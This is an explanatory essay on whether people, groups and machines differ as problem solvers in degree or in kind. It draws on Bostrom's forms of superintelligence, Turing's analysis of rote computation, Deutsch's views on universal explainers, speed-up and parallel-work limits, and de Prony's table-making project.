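# Machines, individual people and groups as problem solvers: differences of degree and differences of kind

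## What it means to differ in degree or in kind

A solver is the person, group or machine that gets the credit for a solution. Psychologists who study teams compare groups with their members, and philosophers and computer scientists who write about artificial intelligence compare machines with both. All of these comparisons raise the question of whether the better solver is only faster or can solve problems that the other never could. The difference is one of degree if the weaker solver can make up the gap by working longer or bringing in help, and one of kind if neither would help.

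A person, a hundred people and a computer can each work out whether 1,000,003 is a prime number, divisible evenly only by 1 and itself. The schoolbook method is to divide it by every prime up to its square root, which is just above 1,000. There are 168 of those primes. One person doing one long division a minute needs two hours and 48 minutes. A hundred people who share the list need two minutes, since nobody has more than two divisions to do. An ordinary processor, at something like a hundred million divisions a second, needs about two microseconds. All three use the same method and find that the number is prime, so one is better than another only in being faster.

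Suppose there are a hundred such numbers to check. The lone person faces up to 280 hours of division, or seven working weeks. A hundred people can take one number each and finish within two hours and 48 minutes. Each number takes as long to check as it did for the lone person, but the group checks them all at the same time.

Division can't show whether the primes ever run out, because however many primes a solver finds, the latest might be the last. Euclid's short proof shows that they don't. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors must be missing from the list. A program that only divides will never find this proof, however long it runs and however many copies of it are running. A solver who has Euclid's idea is better in the sense of being able to solve the problem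 at all.

These cases suggest that two solvers differ in degree, or quantitatively, if the weaker one could close the gap with more time, more memory (including scrap paper) or more copies of itself. If no feasible amount of these would close the gap, the solvers differ in kind, or qualitatively.

For this test, the weaker solver has to close the gap in which problems it can solve, but not the gap in speed. Otherwise every difference in speed would count as a difference of kind. The test is harder to apply when there is a deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is worthless if it takes a week to compute, so the weaker solver can't be given extra time, and extra copies of it help only if the work can be split up. The solver that is weaker on one problem may also be stronger on another. For example, the dividing program beats everyone on 1,000,003 but loses to Euclid on a different problem.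 A verdict therefore applies to a pair of solvers and a class of problems, and rarely to the solvers alone.

### In principle and in practice

The result of the test depends heavily on what counts as "feasible". One can run the test with no limit on resources to find out what the weaker solver could do in principle, or stop at a lifetime or a budget to find out what it could do in practice. These two standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of solvers.

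The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example of this in an endnote to *Superintelligence* (2014). The example uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything that is computable. This ability, given enough time and memory, is called universality. Following the table takes patience but no insight, so an average person with unlimited scrap paper and time could compute the same things. Bostrom writes that a person with an IQ of 85 could learn to do it, and conceivably so could a gifted and docile chimpanzee, but he presumes that the same person could not independently develop general relativity.

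In principle, that person is Einstein's equal, at least if Einstein's thinking was itself a computation, because then some table of rules describes it and the person could patiently work through the table. In practice, somebody would have to supply the table, and the person would be far slower than Einstein. Bostrom cites an estimate of about 86 billion neurons for the adult male brain. Updating each of them once by hand, at one second per neuron, would take some 2,700 years, and neurons can fire up to about 200 times a second.

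Whether two solvers differ in degree or in kind in practice depends on the budget of time and money. Checking a twenty-digit prime by the schoolbook method can take up to 455 million divisions. At one a minute, without sleep, that is about 866 years, so a lone person with a pencil cannot do it. Three thousand people, working in three eight-hour shifts of a thousand, could finish in under eleven months. The difference between the lone person and the computer is therefore one of kind if the budget is only the rest of that person's life, and one of degree if there is money for a large staff. A claim that two solvers differ in kind means little unless it specifies a budget. Because the definition includes the word "feasible", both terms refer to what is possible in practice unless otherwise stated.

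### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's list of the ways a mind can be better has become a common starting point. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains, and he divides it into three forms.

A speed superintelligence does all that a human intellect can do, only much faster, by which he means several orders of magnitude. His simplest case is a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed it would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon; at a million times, it would get through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. (The writer Vernor Vinge had earlier called this weak superhumanity, to set it apart from a strong form that also thinks better.)

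A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Firms, academic fields and countries are familiar small-scale versions. Bostrom imagines a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be living there at the same time. Each part must itself be an intelligent agent, so a single simulated brain spread over many processors does not count as a collective. A speed superintelligence is compared with a human mind, but a collective one has to outperform today's groups, including present-day humanity as a whole, so a company does not come close to qualifying just because it solves problems no employee could solve alone.

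A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom admits that this idea is murky, since nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range, so he explains it by comparing human minds with lesser ones. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and humans have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively. None of these animals has complex structured language or much abstract reasoning. By the substitution test, more computing power and greater numbers have not closed the gap. Bostrom also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune but think normally in most other respects. This suggests that some talents need their own circuitry and do not come with general brainpower. There may then be talents that no human has,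 and a quality superintelligence would surpass us roughly as we surpass elephants.

There are no sharp borders between the forms. Bostrom says that if the members of a collective become integrated enough, they may turn into one large mind, and a collective superintelligence could become a quality superintelligence.

He then separates what each form can do itself, its direct reach, from what it can do by first building other solvers or tools, its indirect reach. He claims that all three forms have equal indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. He puts present-day humans in the same class, supposing that we can eventually create some form of superintelligence, though any of the three would create the others sooner than we could create the first. He sees no definite ordering in direct reach. Other things equal, speed suits long chains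 of sequential steps, and a collective suits work that splits into parts or needs many perspectives. He ranks quality highest "in some vague sense", because it might solve problems that are for all practical purposes beyond the direct reach of the other two.

The distinction between direct and indirect reach affects the substitution test. A weaker solver given a thousand extra years might spend them building a better solver, which then finds the answer. If that counts as closing the gap, Bostrom's claim implies that humans hardly differ in kind from the three forms of superintelligence, though they still differ in kind from elephants. Bostrom does not count it when he compares direct reach. He says a loosely integrated collective might be unable to solve certain problems except by first amplifying its own intelligence. People who disagree about whether machines could differ from us in kind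 may do so only because some mean direct reach and others mean indirect reach.

The three forms of superintelligence also may not be three separate ways of being better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares intelligence to baking: a better baker bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes, or bakes better ones. On this view, a collective looks more like a means to one of these than a separate way of being better. The guide also argues that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective can, at least as well, because a collective needs work that splits into parallel parts, usually has more communication overhead, and cannot finish any single part as quickly. It offers a possible counterexample, that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but replies that one fast system could use different approaches at different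 times. This is plausible for a machine that can be designed to be versatile. For a person, it assumes without argument that more time would be enough to learn what colleagues know and to drop one's own habits of thought.

### Four yardsticks for a group

Whether a group does "better" also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose four people each spend an hour alone on a ten-question quiz and score 4, 5, 6 and 9. They then spend an hour together on a similar quiz and score 8.

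The group does better than its average member, who scores 6, which psychologists call weak synergy. It does worse than its best member, who scores 9, so it falls short of strong synergy. Definitions of strong synergy vary. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a study of teams of AI systems, includes groups that match or exceed their best member. The review *Collective intelligence in teams* requires a group to do better than its best member. A group that copies its best member's answers meets the first definition but not the second. The first is the more common-sense test of whether teamwork wastes talent, but a tie is no evidence of a difference of kind, because the best member could have done as well alone.

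A nominal group has as many people as the real group, but they work separately, and the experimenter compares their best or combined result with the real group's. If each of the ten questions had a right answer on at least one of the four sheets, the best possible combined score is 10, compared with the real group's 8. Some of the difference may be process loss, the part of a group's potential that is lost in coordination, motivation or discussion. But the comparison is harsh, because picking the right sheet for each question takes an answer key, while the real group has to work out whom to believe. A less demanding comparison combines the separate answers by a rule, such as an average or a vote. The lecture notes *Group Problem Solving* list this as the "statisticized group", along with the average, best and worst individual.

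"Best member" can shift in meaning from the person with the top score to whoever was right on each question. Pappu and colleagues measure a team's shortfall as the best member's score minus the team's score, divided by the best member's score. The quiz group falls short by 11% if the best score is 9 and by 20% if it is 10. On the academic benchmarks in their study, the expert is whichever model does best on each question. That is a much higher standard than the best single model over the whole test, and a team could fall short of it and still outscore every one of its members.

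The remaining comparison is between the group and one person given the group's total hours. Four people who meet for an hour use four person-hours, so the best member gets four hours alone. If she then gets all ten questions right, the meeting's only advantage was that it finished sooner. If she still misses a question that the group got right, the group may have had something that her extra hours could not replace, such as a fact that only a colleague knew. But she could feasibly be given far more than four hours, and with four months she might have looked the fact up.

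This is the substitution test applied to groups, and the other yardsticks cannot replace it. A group can beat its average member just because the weaker members listened to the stronger ones. Beating a nominal group, in which people work apart and pool their results, shows that interaction added something, but not whether one person could have done the same with more time. Claims about groups often go no further than this. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, a study of decision rules in groups, describes collective competencies as the ability to accomplish things that "cannot be achieved by the aggregation of individual (cognitive) efforts". Read strictly, that only requires beating a nominal group. To establish a difference of kind, someone must also rule out that one person could do the same with more time.

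### The main positions

Some hold that groups differ from individuals only in degree, because a single mind with enough time and memory could take every step the group's members took. Others hold that groups can differ in kind, because interaction among members can produce solutions that no member would reach alone with any feasible amount of extra time. Bostrom and those who follow him hold that machines can differ in kind from both people and groups, because a mind of higher quality might solve problems that no number of ordinary minds could. The physicist David Deutsch denies that anything above a certain threshold differs in kind. He argues that a mind able to create explanations is already universal and is limited only by its speed and memory.

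## Whether one patient person could do whatever a group or a machine does

The idea that one person could carry out every step of a group's or a machine's work goes back to the 1930s, when "computer" was a job title. Thousands of people in business, government and research calculated by hand, following fixed rules. The mathematician Alan Turing worked out what machines can compute by asking what such a person does.

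### Turing's human computer

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, breaks a person's calculation down into its simplest parts. The person writes symbols on squared paper, and one long strip of squares would do as well as a page. The number of different symbols must be finite, because otherwise some would look too alike to tell apart. The person can take in only a few squares at a glance. For example, nobody can tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number without comparing them digit by digit. Turing also assumes that only finitely many "states of mind" matter. The state of mind and the symbols in view determine what the person does next, which is to change a symbol or look at a nearby square, and perhaps to change state of mind.

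A machine with one internal setting for each state of mind can follow the same rules. Turing's first example has four settings. In the first, the machine prints 0 and moves one square to the right; in the second, it only moves right; in the third, it prints 1 and moves right; in the fourth, it moves right and returns to the first setting. It prints an endless row of alternating 0s and 1s with gaps between them. Anyone who can read the four rules can follow them too.

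A person doesn't need a better memory to follow a longer table of rules, because they can write more on the paper and keep less in their head. Turing describes an extreme case, in which a worker does one step at a sitting, writes a note of instructions, then leaves and forgets all about the work. The note has to be good enough for someone to carry out one more step and write the next note. The full state of the work is then on paper, so it makes no difference whether the same person comes back.

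Turing describes a universal machine, whose fixed table of instructions lets it do the work of any other Turing machine once a description of that machine is on its tape. A person who has learned this one table can therefore imitate any Turing machine whose description they have, without learning a new table for each job.

Turing concluded that his machines can do every calculation that a person can do by rote. The logician Alonzo Church independently made an equivalent claim, and together the two are known as the Church–Turing thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines working by rote as following a finite list of exact instructions, with only pencil and paper, in a finite number of steps and without insight. According to an earlier edition, the main evidence for the thesis is that every such method anyone has examined can run on a Turing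 machine, and that several very different attempts to define rote calculation precisely have all picked out the same class of calculations. Turing did not think anyone could prove the thesis, and he described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by rote. An argument that a person can imitate a machine or another mind goes in the opposite direction and needs an extra premise.

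1. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the table of any Turing machine.
2. For whatever a given machine or mind does to solve a problem, some Turing machine computes the same result.
3. So a person with enough paper and time, and the right table, can reproduce that result.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise if we ignore what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "contingencies such as boredom, death, or insufficiency of paper". The second premise is true of ordinary digital computers, which run on programs. For brains it is a claim about physics, and neither Church nor Turing argued for it in 1936. Deutsch proposed in 1985, without proof, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. It is still unknown whether a Turing machine can simulate every such system to any chosen accuracy. Some researchers have described hypothetical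 devices that would use the slowing of time by gravity to compute things that no Turing machine can. If brains had a similar power, a person working by rote could not reproduce everything brains do.

Turing also proved that no single Turing machine can correctly determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will go on printing digits for ever. If the thesis is right, no person working by rote can either, and nor can a million such people, since one of them could do all the others' jobs in turn. Turing thought that, as far as anyone then knew, people might be able to work out as many of the answers as they liked, but would need an "essentially new method" from time to time. A solver that never ran out of new methods would differ in kind from every Turing machine, even one with unlimited time and paper. Nobody has shown that any person, group or machine is such a solver.

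### One person in place of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 engineers each work 2,000 hours over a year to design an aircraft. Everything that goes into the design is either a thought one of them has or a message one of them sends to another. When they vote or average their estimates, the result may be one that no single engineer came up with, but it is a simple calculation.

One person could then try to do the whole job with 1,000 notebooks, one for each engineer. She opens the first notebook, does an hour of that engineer's work, copies any messages into the recipients' notebooks, and writes a note on how to carry on. Then she turns to the next notebook. After 1,000 turns, she has completed one hour of the group's year.

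The engineers work at the same time and she works on them one after another, but she can largely make up for this by holding back each message until she has finished everyone's hour, so that nobody reacts to news too early. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a universal Turing machine cannot carry out the steps of a system whose parts all change at once, but can still calculate what the system will do. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy extended Turing's analysis to machines with many parts working in parallel, assuming that the parts can't be arbitrarily small or send signals arbitrarily fast. Later authors found systems that his assumptions don't cover, including some without a common clock, but that alone does not show that a Turing machine can't imitate them.

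The engineers work two million hours in total, which would take one person 1,000 years at the same 2,000 hours a year. If she also needs ten minutes each turn to read and update an engineer's notebook, this bookkeeping adds 167 years over two million one-hour turns. If the engineers talk constantly, she may have to switch notebooks every minute, and the bookkeeping then takes 10,000 years, ten times as long as the work itself. A group whose members rarely talk therefore takes much less time to imitate than one whose members talk all the time.

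Even 1,167 years is about 29 careers of 40 years each, more than any one person has. Turing's notes of instructions would let a successor take over when the lone designer retires, but then about thirty people would have designed the aircraft, and they would also be a group, spread over time. As with the twenty-digit prime, the thousand engineers differ in kind from the lone designer if the time allowed is one lifetime, and only in degree if it is enough for a long line of successors.

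This is the strongest argument that a group is only an individual with more hours and more memory. Its weakness is that the instruction to "do an hour of that engineer's work" could mean two very different things.

The lone designer could think the problem through herself, using whatever is in the notebook. This takes about an hour for each hour of the engineer's time. The method doesn't depend on thinking being computation, because a human mind does the thinking either way. But she has to be capable of the thoughts the engineer would have had. Suppose the stress analyst spots a flaw because a bridge she worked on twenty years earlier cracked in the same way. The lone designer will miss it unless the bridge is in the notebook and she knows enough about stress to see the connection. If the project draws on fifty specialities and each takes five years to learn, her training alone takes 250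 years. She also has to criticise her own proposals as hard as a rival would, right after spending an hour believing in them.

Alternatively, she could work by rote through a complete description of the engineer's brain, though nobody has such a description of anyone's brain. If the description is right and brains are computable, she is certain to reproduce the engineer's thoughts, but very slowly. Updating one neuron a second by hand, she would need about 545,000 years to reproduce one second of one engineer's brain activity. Reproducing the group's year would take nearly four million billion years, more than 280,000 times the age of the universe.

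The estimate of 1,000 years therefore holds only if one person can learn to think like each of the thousand. No theorem about computation settles whether this is possible, because the answer depends on how much people differ and how much they can learn.

Some jobs also need people in different places at the same moment. Two observers on two hills can locate a lightning flash by each taking its direction. One person can do the calculation afterwards but can't stand on both hills at once. Instruments could take the readings for her, so being in one place limits what she can observe more than how well she can think.

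Mistakes are a more general problem. Turing (1950) remarked that "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic" would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine. Extra time makes up for slowness, but a longer calculation has more chances for error, and one wrong symbol near the start can ruin everything after it.

### Twenty poodles

Bostrom (1997) gives a solution to the problem of mistakes in *Genius dogs*. While writing a paper on superintelligence, he asked a mailing list whether speeding up a human brain enough would make it a superintelligence, and whether the same was true of a dog's brain.

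Bostrom thought that a human with scrap paper could do whatever a finite superintelligence does, "provided she run an appropriate program", because what the superintelligence does is also computable. He assumed that Roger Penrose, who argues that human thought is not computable, is wrong. He also set aside the possibility of infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the worry that the universe might not contain enough matter for the paper. He guessed that the program could be short enough to memorise, perhaps a few facts about the layout of a neural network and a simple rule for how it learns. If it were too long to memorise, it could be written on the scrap paper.

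His procedure for the dogs, named "Cani da Vinci", starts with a few months of teaching twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. The next step is to upload their brains to a virtual computer running on a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer as big as a planet. The simulated poodles run back and forth along a virtual tape, carrying out simple instructions that are displayed on one side of it so the dogs don't have to remember them.

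A poodle will eventually get bored and make mistakes, but all twenty won't get bored at exactly the same time. The output is therefore whatever most of the dogs choose, and any dog that chose differently gets a virtual electric shock to bring it back to what it learned. The program can be the short recipe for intelligence, if there is one, or a simulation of a human genius's brain. "Amazing feats of genius are performed by this dog house", Bostrom writes. He ends by predicting that another member of the list will suggest that superintelligences might arrange human organisations so that they perform intelligent tasks, for the fun of watching, as we watch circus animals.

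The vote works very well if the dogs make their mistakes independently. If each poodle gets one step in twenty wrong, ten or more will be wrong together, which is enough to tie or lose the vote, only about once in 88 million steps. This is still too often for a simulated brain, because updating 86 billion neurons once would involve nearly a thousand bad steps. With a hundred poodles, the chance of a bad step falls below one in 10<sup>37</sup>. But adding more poodles doesn't help if one shade of green confuses them all.

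A lone person can use the same method by doing each step many times and keeping the most common result. This multiplies the time she needs, and it fails in the same way, since someone who has misunderstood an instruction will probably misunderstand it again. If her slips are independent, she can make up for them by spending more time, and the difference between her and a reliable machine is again one of degree.

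Whether the dogs are geniuses is another matter. If we give the same poodles a payroll program, they will work out wages and show no sign of genius. If we keep the genius program and replace the poodles with clerks or transistors, the feats continue. What the dog house can do changes with the program and stays the same when the dogs change, so the intelligence is in the program. The dogs contribute only obedience and, through the vote, accuracy. (Vinge's question of whether a dog's mind would reach human insight if it ran fast enough is a different one, because his dog would have to rely on its own ideas.)

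A person who works by rote through a superintelligence's program can do whatever the program does in the sense that a poodle can do whatever Einstein did. A beginner working through the printed code of a strong chess program would probably beat a grandmaster by post, if the grandmaster didn't mind waiting years for each move. But the beginner could not say why any of her moves was good, and she would lose without the printout.

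### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch thinks people can understand anything that any being can understand, which is a bolder claim than that they can run any program. He divides his argument into hardware and software in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *David Deutsch*.

On hardware, he says brains are Turing-complete, meaning they can run any program given enough speed and memory. All the limits of our hardware "boil down to speed and memory capacity", and we can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He gives the same answer to the suggestion that some abilities, such as love or mathematical insight, need special circuits that a person might be born without. Such circuits would exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial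 device could compute which signals to send and give the person the missing ability.

On software, he holds that people are universal explainers. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he says that people differ from apes and from every existing program because they can create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising the guesses. Apes can learn useful behaviour from one another without understanding what it is for. In the interview he gives the example of a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest it has never seen. The wolf has to find a new path around the trees, but it does so with a program in its genes, and the next wolf in the same situation would do the same. When people round a campfire make up a story about the wolf, the task takes less sophisticated programming but requires creativity.

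Deutsch therefore believes in one difference of kind, between solvers that can create explanations and solvers that can't. He attributes this difference to the program, as he does with the poodles. He thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons, though he considers it highly immoral to try. He also thinks that people and any artificial minds that can create explanations have the same range.

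The obvious objection is that real people have small memories and short lives. Deutsch accepts that this limits us at present. He says that he and Patel can have only so many conversations because both may be dead in a hundred years, and that some route-planning problems would take us longer than the age of the universe. But he argues that technology can give us whatever speed and memory any other being has. Patel doubts that we can expand human brains so easily. Even if we can, Deutsch's argument concerns indirect reach, because we would first have to build the technology. A machine that already has the memory can solve the problem now, so until we catch up, the difference may well be one of kind in practice.

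The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aliens may understand things that we can't, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. In his view, more hardware would not help us, because our brains would not suit those concepts as the aliens' brains would. Deutsch replies that special hardware is still only a computer, which we could imitate or attach to ourselves. He also thinks that believing in truths only superhumans could explain means giving up on the idea that the world is explicable, and he compares it to believing in the supernatural. This second reply is weak, because the world could be fully explicable to some minds but not to ours without anything supernatural being involved.

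Patel also applies the objection to people who seem unable to learn quantum theory. By his figures, 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asks whether such a person could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replies that brain damage can make some tasks impossible, but that it can't explain a group as large as a quarter of the population, so the difference must be in software. He gives the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to go through learning it. Some of Deutsch's own relatives, who had to emigrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Deutsch thinks someone who grew up thinking in terms of pride and fear rather than logic could learn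 quantum theory, but would first have to learn much of a new culture.

Patel is not convinced, and asks why people would choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs. He adds that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which he thinks a difference in hardware explains much better. Deutsch answers that correlations are everywhere, and that adults may treat the twins alike because of some shared trait nobody has thought to measure. He concedes that the hardware theory "might be true".

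His answers show that the twin data don't refute him, but the answers give little reason to believe him. If he can blame every failure to learn on a lack of motivation or the wrong culture, no failure can count against his theory. The stories about languages don't help much, since nearly everyone learns at least one language and few people learn quantum theory. A course that took adults from the lowest level of literacy to quantum theory in a reasonable number of years would be better evidence. Without it, universality may be true in principle while many differences between people are still differences of kind in practice.

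The chess beginner raises a further objection, that carrying out steps is not the same as understanding them. Deutsch can agree. In the Oxford Martin School essay he writes that the running program is the person, and the computer it runs on is not. If someone works through an artificial mind's program by hand, then on his view the running program is a second person, and the understanding belongs to it. (Philosophers have long argued about people who act out a program in this way.)

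But with this answer, Deutsch can no longer infer that people can understand everything from their ability to compute everything. Somebody has to give a universal computer its program, but a universal explainer has to come up with the explanation itself, or at least grasp someone else's. Deutsch himself says that nobody yet knows how brains do this. Until someone does, nobody can check whether the human ability to explain is unlimited or just much greater than an ape's.

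### An argument that proves too much

If a group differs from an individual only in degree because one person could imitate it by rote, then the same is true of any superintelligence that runs on a computer, since a person could work through its program by hand given enough paper and time. This holds whether the program is a human mind run a million times faster or one that thinks in ways no human ever has. Poodles can work through the program too, so by the same reasoning Einstein differs only in degree from a group of poodles.

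The argument that one patient person could do whatever a group does applies equally to machines, which is a problem for anybody who holds that a group is only an individual with more hours, while a machine might think in better ways. If imitation by rote counts, neither groups nor machines differ in kind from an individual. If it doesn't count, because somebody has to supply the program, then the argument can't show that groups differ only in degree. Bostrom follows the stricter rule when he presumes that a person with an IQ of 85 could not independently develop general relativity. For groups, the same rule makes the test whether one member would have found the solution alone, not whether she could have copied out the steps afterwards.

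There is still a possible reason for treating groups and machines differently. The lone designer might take each engineer's part by actually thinking, which would take about 1,000 years, but could take a superintelligence's part only by rote, which would take more time than anyone could have. The group would then differ from her only in degree, and the machine by more than that. But this assumes that the members' minds are enough alike for one person to take all their parts. A person with amusia, who can't recognise a simple tune, could not take the first violinist's part in a quartet's rehearsals however many years she had. Deutsch would object instead that a person could learn to follow the superintelligence's explanations too. Defending the asymmetry would require evidence about how much people's minds differ from one another and how far a machine's could differ from all of them, and Turing's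 analysis doesn't cover either question.

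## What more speed and more workers buy

Speed and numbers should be the easiest advantages to make up for, since the weaker solver needs only more time or more copies of itself, though how much more depends heavily on the problem. A millionfold speed-up can let a solver handle a problem a million times larger, or only slightly larger. Extra workers can also help a lot or very little.

### A thousand years in a working day

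Bostrom claims that a mind running a million times faster than ours could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. This is correct if the mind never rests, because a thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, so the work would take 8.8 hours. If a year of intellectual work means the 2,000 hours of an ordinary job, the work would take two hours.

Bostrom is less careful in a passage from his book that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Someone drops a teacup, and a mind running at ten thousand times human speed watches it fall for several hours. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like an hour and a quarter to that mind.

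Still, the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. At a million times human speed, waiting a day for bacteria to grow would feel like waiting 2,700 years. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggests that a fast mind could partly cope by being tiny or virtual, though this would not make the bacteria grow faster.

Even when a problem takes only thought, a faster solver may not get much further. A millionfold speed-up lets it take a million times as many steps in the same time, but the number of steps needed can grow much faster than the size of the problem. The table shows what the speed-up does for a solver that could previously only just manage a problem of size 20 in the time it had.

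| Steps for a problem of size n | Example | Largest size after a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| n | Reading through a list of n names | 20 million |
| n² | Filling in a table with n rows and n columns | 20,000 |
| 2<sup>n</sup> | Trying every setting of n on-off switches | About 40 |
| (n − 1)!/2 | Checking every round trip through n cities | 24 |

In the second row, the feasible size grows a thousandfold, because a thousand squared is a million. In the third, each extra switch doubles the work, and twenty doublings make about a million. (Chess programs face similar growth, because each extra move they look ahead multiplies the positions they have to examine.)

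The last row is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city once. With 20 cities, there are about 61 million billion possible trips. Adding four cities multiplies that number by 20 × 21 × 22 × 23, or 212,520, which a millionfold speed-up can handle. A fifth extra city would multiply it by another 24, making the increase more than a millionfold in total. A million workers at the old speed could also handle 24 cities, since they can divide the trips among themselves.

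### Escaping the worst case

These figures assume that the solver keeps using the same method. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a *Washington Post* claim that a laptop would take 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is about right for a laptop that checks routes one by one, at 800 million a second. But the mathematician William Cook and his colleagues have found a walking tour of 81,998 bars and proved that none is shorter. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, so no speed-up would have let them check every one.

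The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes how Keld Helsgaun, who specialises in finding short tours, found a very good one within an hour of receiving the table of walking times. It was less than four hours longer than the best possible tour, a difference of about 0.09% in a walk of 178 days. The next day he combined 47 tours into one that turned out to be the shortest.

Proving this took much longer. The team used an easier version of the problem, in which the traveller can split up and send, say, half of himself down each of two roads. At every stop, the fractions on the connecting roads must add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. The fractions on the roads between any set of stops and the remaining stops must also add up to at least two, which rules out separate loops. Every real tour satisfies these rules, so the best real tour can't be shorter than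 the best split-up one. The team raised this lower limit by adding more rules that all real tours satisfy. They also divided the problem into cases, such as tours that use a certain road and tours that don't. Eventually the limit reached the length of Helsgaun's tour.

The whole job took three months and, by a rough estimate, 44 years of processor time spread over many processors. A 2018 tour of 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years of processor time. The Korean tour has 65% more stops but took less than a fifth of the processor time. The researchers had changed their strategy to keep the number of cases small, but they say they can't tell whether they were also lucky with this map.

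No known method is fast for every set of cities, so some problems may still be as hard as the table suggests. But someone planning deliveries has one particular map and would probably be happy with a route 0.09% too long. A better method would help that person more than any feasible speed-up. In practice, a program that can only check routes one by one differs in kind from Cook's team, as the dividing program does from Euclid. A fast human-like mind has an advantage over both programs because it can use some of its extra time to look for a better method.

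### Sharing out the work

Some work divides perfectly among workers. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example that ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. But if a patient needs twenty weekly sessions, ten therapists can't complete the treatment in two weeks.

The time a group needs depends on the total amount of work and on the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Suppose it takes 400 days of work to investigate a plane crash, and the longest chain takes 50 days. Divers have to recover the flight recorder before engineers can decode it, and a laboratory can't test the faulty part until engineers have used the data to identify it. One investigator would need 400 days and a group of any size would need at least 50, so a group can be at most eight times faster.

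Ten investigators who can each do any step will need between 50 and 90 days, as long as nobody sits idle when a step can be started. When all ten are busy, they do ten days' work in a day, so there can be at most 40 such days. On any other day, someone is idle because every step that can be started is already under way. The longest remaining chain then gets a day shorter, which can happen at most 50 times.

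Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s, covers the simpler case in which part of a job divides perfectly and the rest doesn't divide at all. If p is the share that divides and n is the number of workers, the group is faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 95% of a 1,000-hour job can be divided among workers, one person still has to do 50 hours alone, and the group can share the other 950. With 20 workers the job takes 97.5 hours, about ten times faster than with one. With 1,000 workers it takes about 51 hours, nearly 20 times faster, and even a million workers can't get it below 50. A single worker who is 20 times faster than the others would finish the whole job in 50 hours, about an hour sooner than the 1,000 workers.

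But a large staff can also take on a larger job. If the 50 hours are preparation that takes the same time however much work follows, a thousand people can then work for 950 hours each. In 1,000 hours they would do about 950 times as much as one person. Amdahl's law limits how much sooner a group can finish a given job, but not how much the group can do if there is plenty of divisible work.

The law also leaves out the time that workers spend talking to one another. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends 15 minutes talking with each colleague. In a team of ten, each person talks for just over two hours a week. The team gets the most other work done with 80 or 81 members, who each spend about half the week talking. Beyond that, each new member takes up more of the others' working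 time than they contribute, and in a team of 161, talking fills the whole week.

Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If every ten people have a supervisor, and every ten supervisors have one too, a thousand workers need 111 supervisors and nobody deals regularly with more than eleven people. But a message between two workers in distant departments may have to pass through five other people. The arrangement works best when the workers have little to tell one another.

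### Making logarithms like pins

The French government set up a group of this kind in the 1790s. The government had adopted the decimal system and wanted an enormous set of new mathematical tables, including the logarithms of every number from 1 to 200,000, which let people multiply by adding. Gaspard de Prony, who led the work, calculated that he would not live long enough to finish, even with three or four skilled helpers. He then found Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop and opened it at the chapter on how workers divide the work of making pins. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalls deciding to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

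Charles Babbage (1832), in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, describes how de Prony organized the work of making mathematical tables. Five or six of the best mathematicians in France chose the formulas that would be easiest for many people to use at once. Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into numbers, gave these to the calculators and checked the results. The 60 to 80 calculators only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. The finished tables filled seventeen large volumes.

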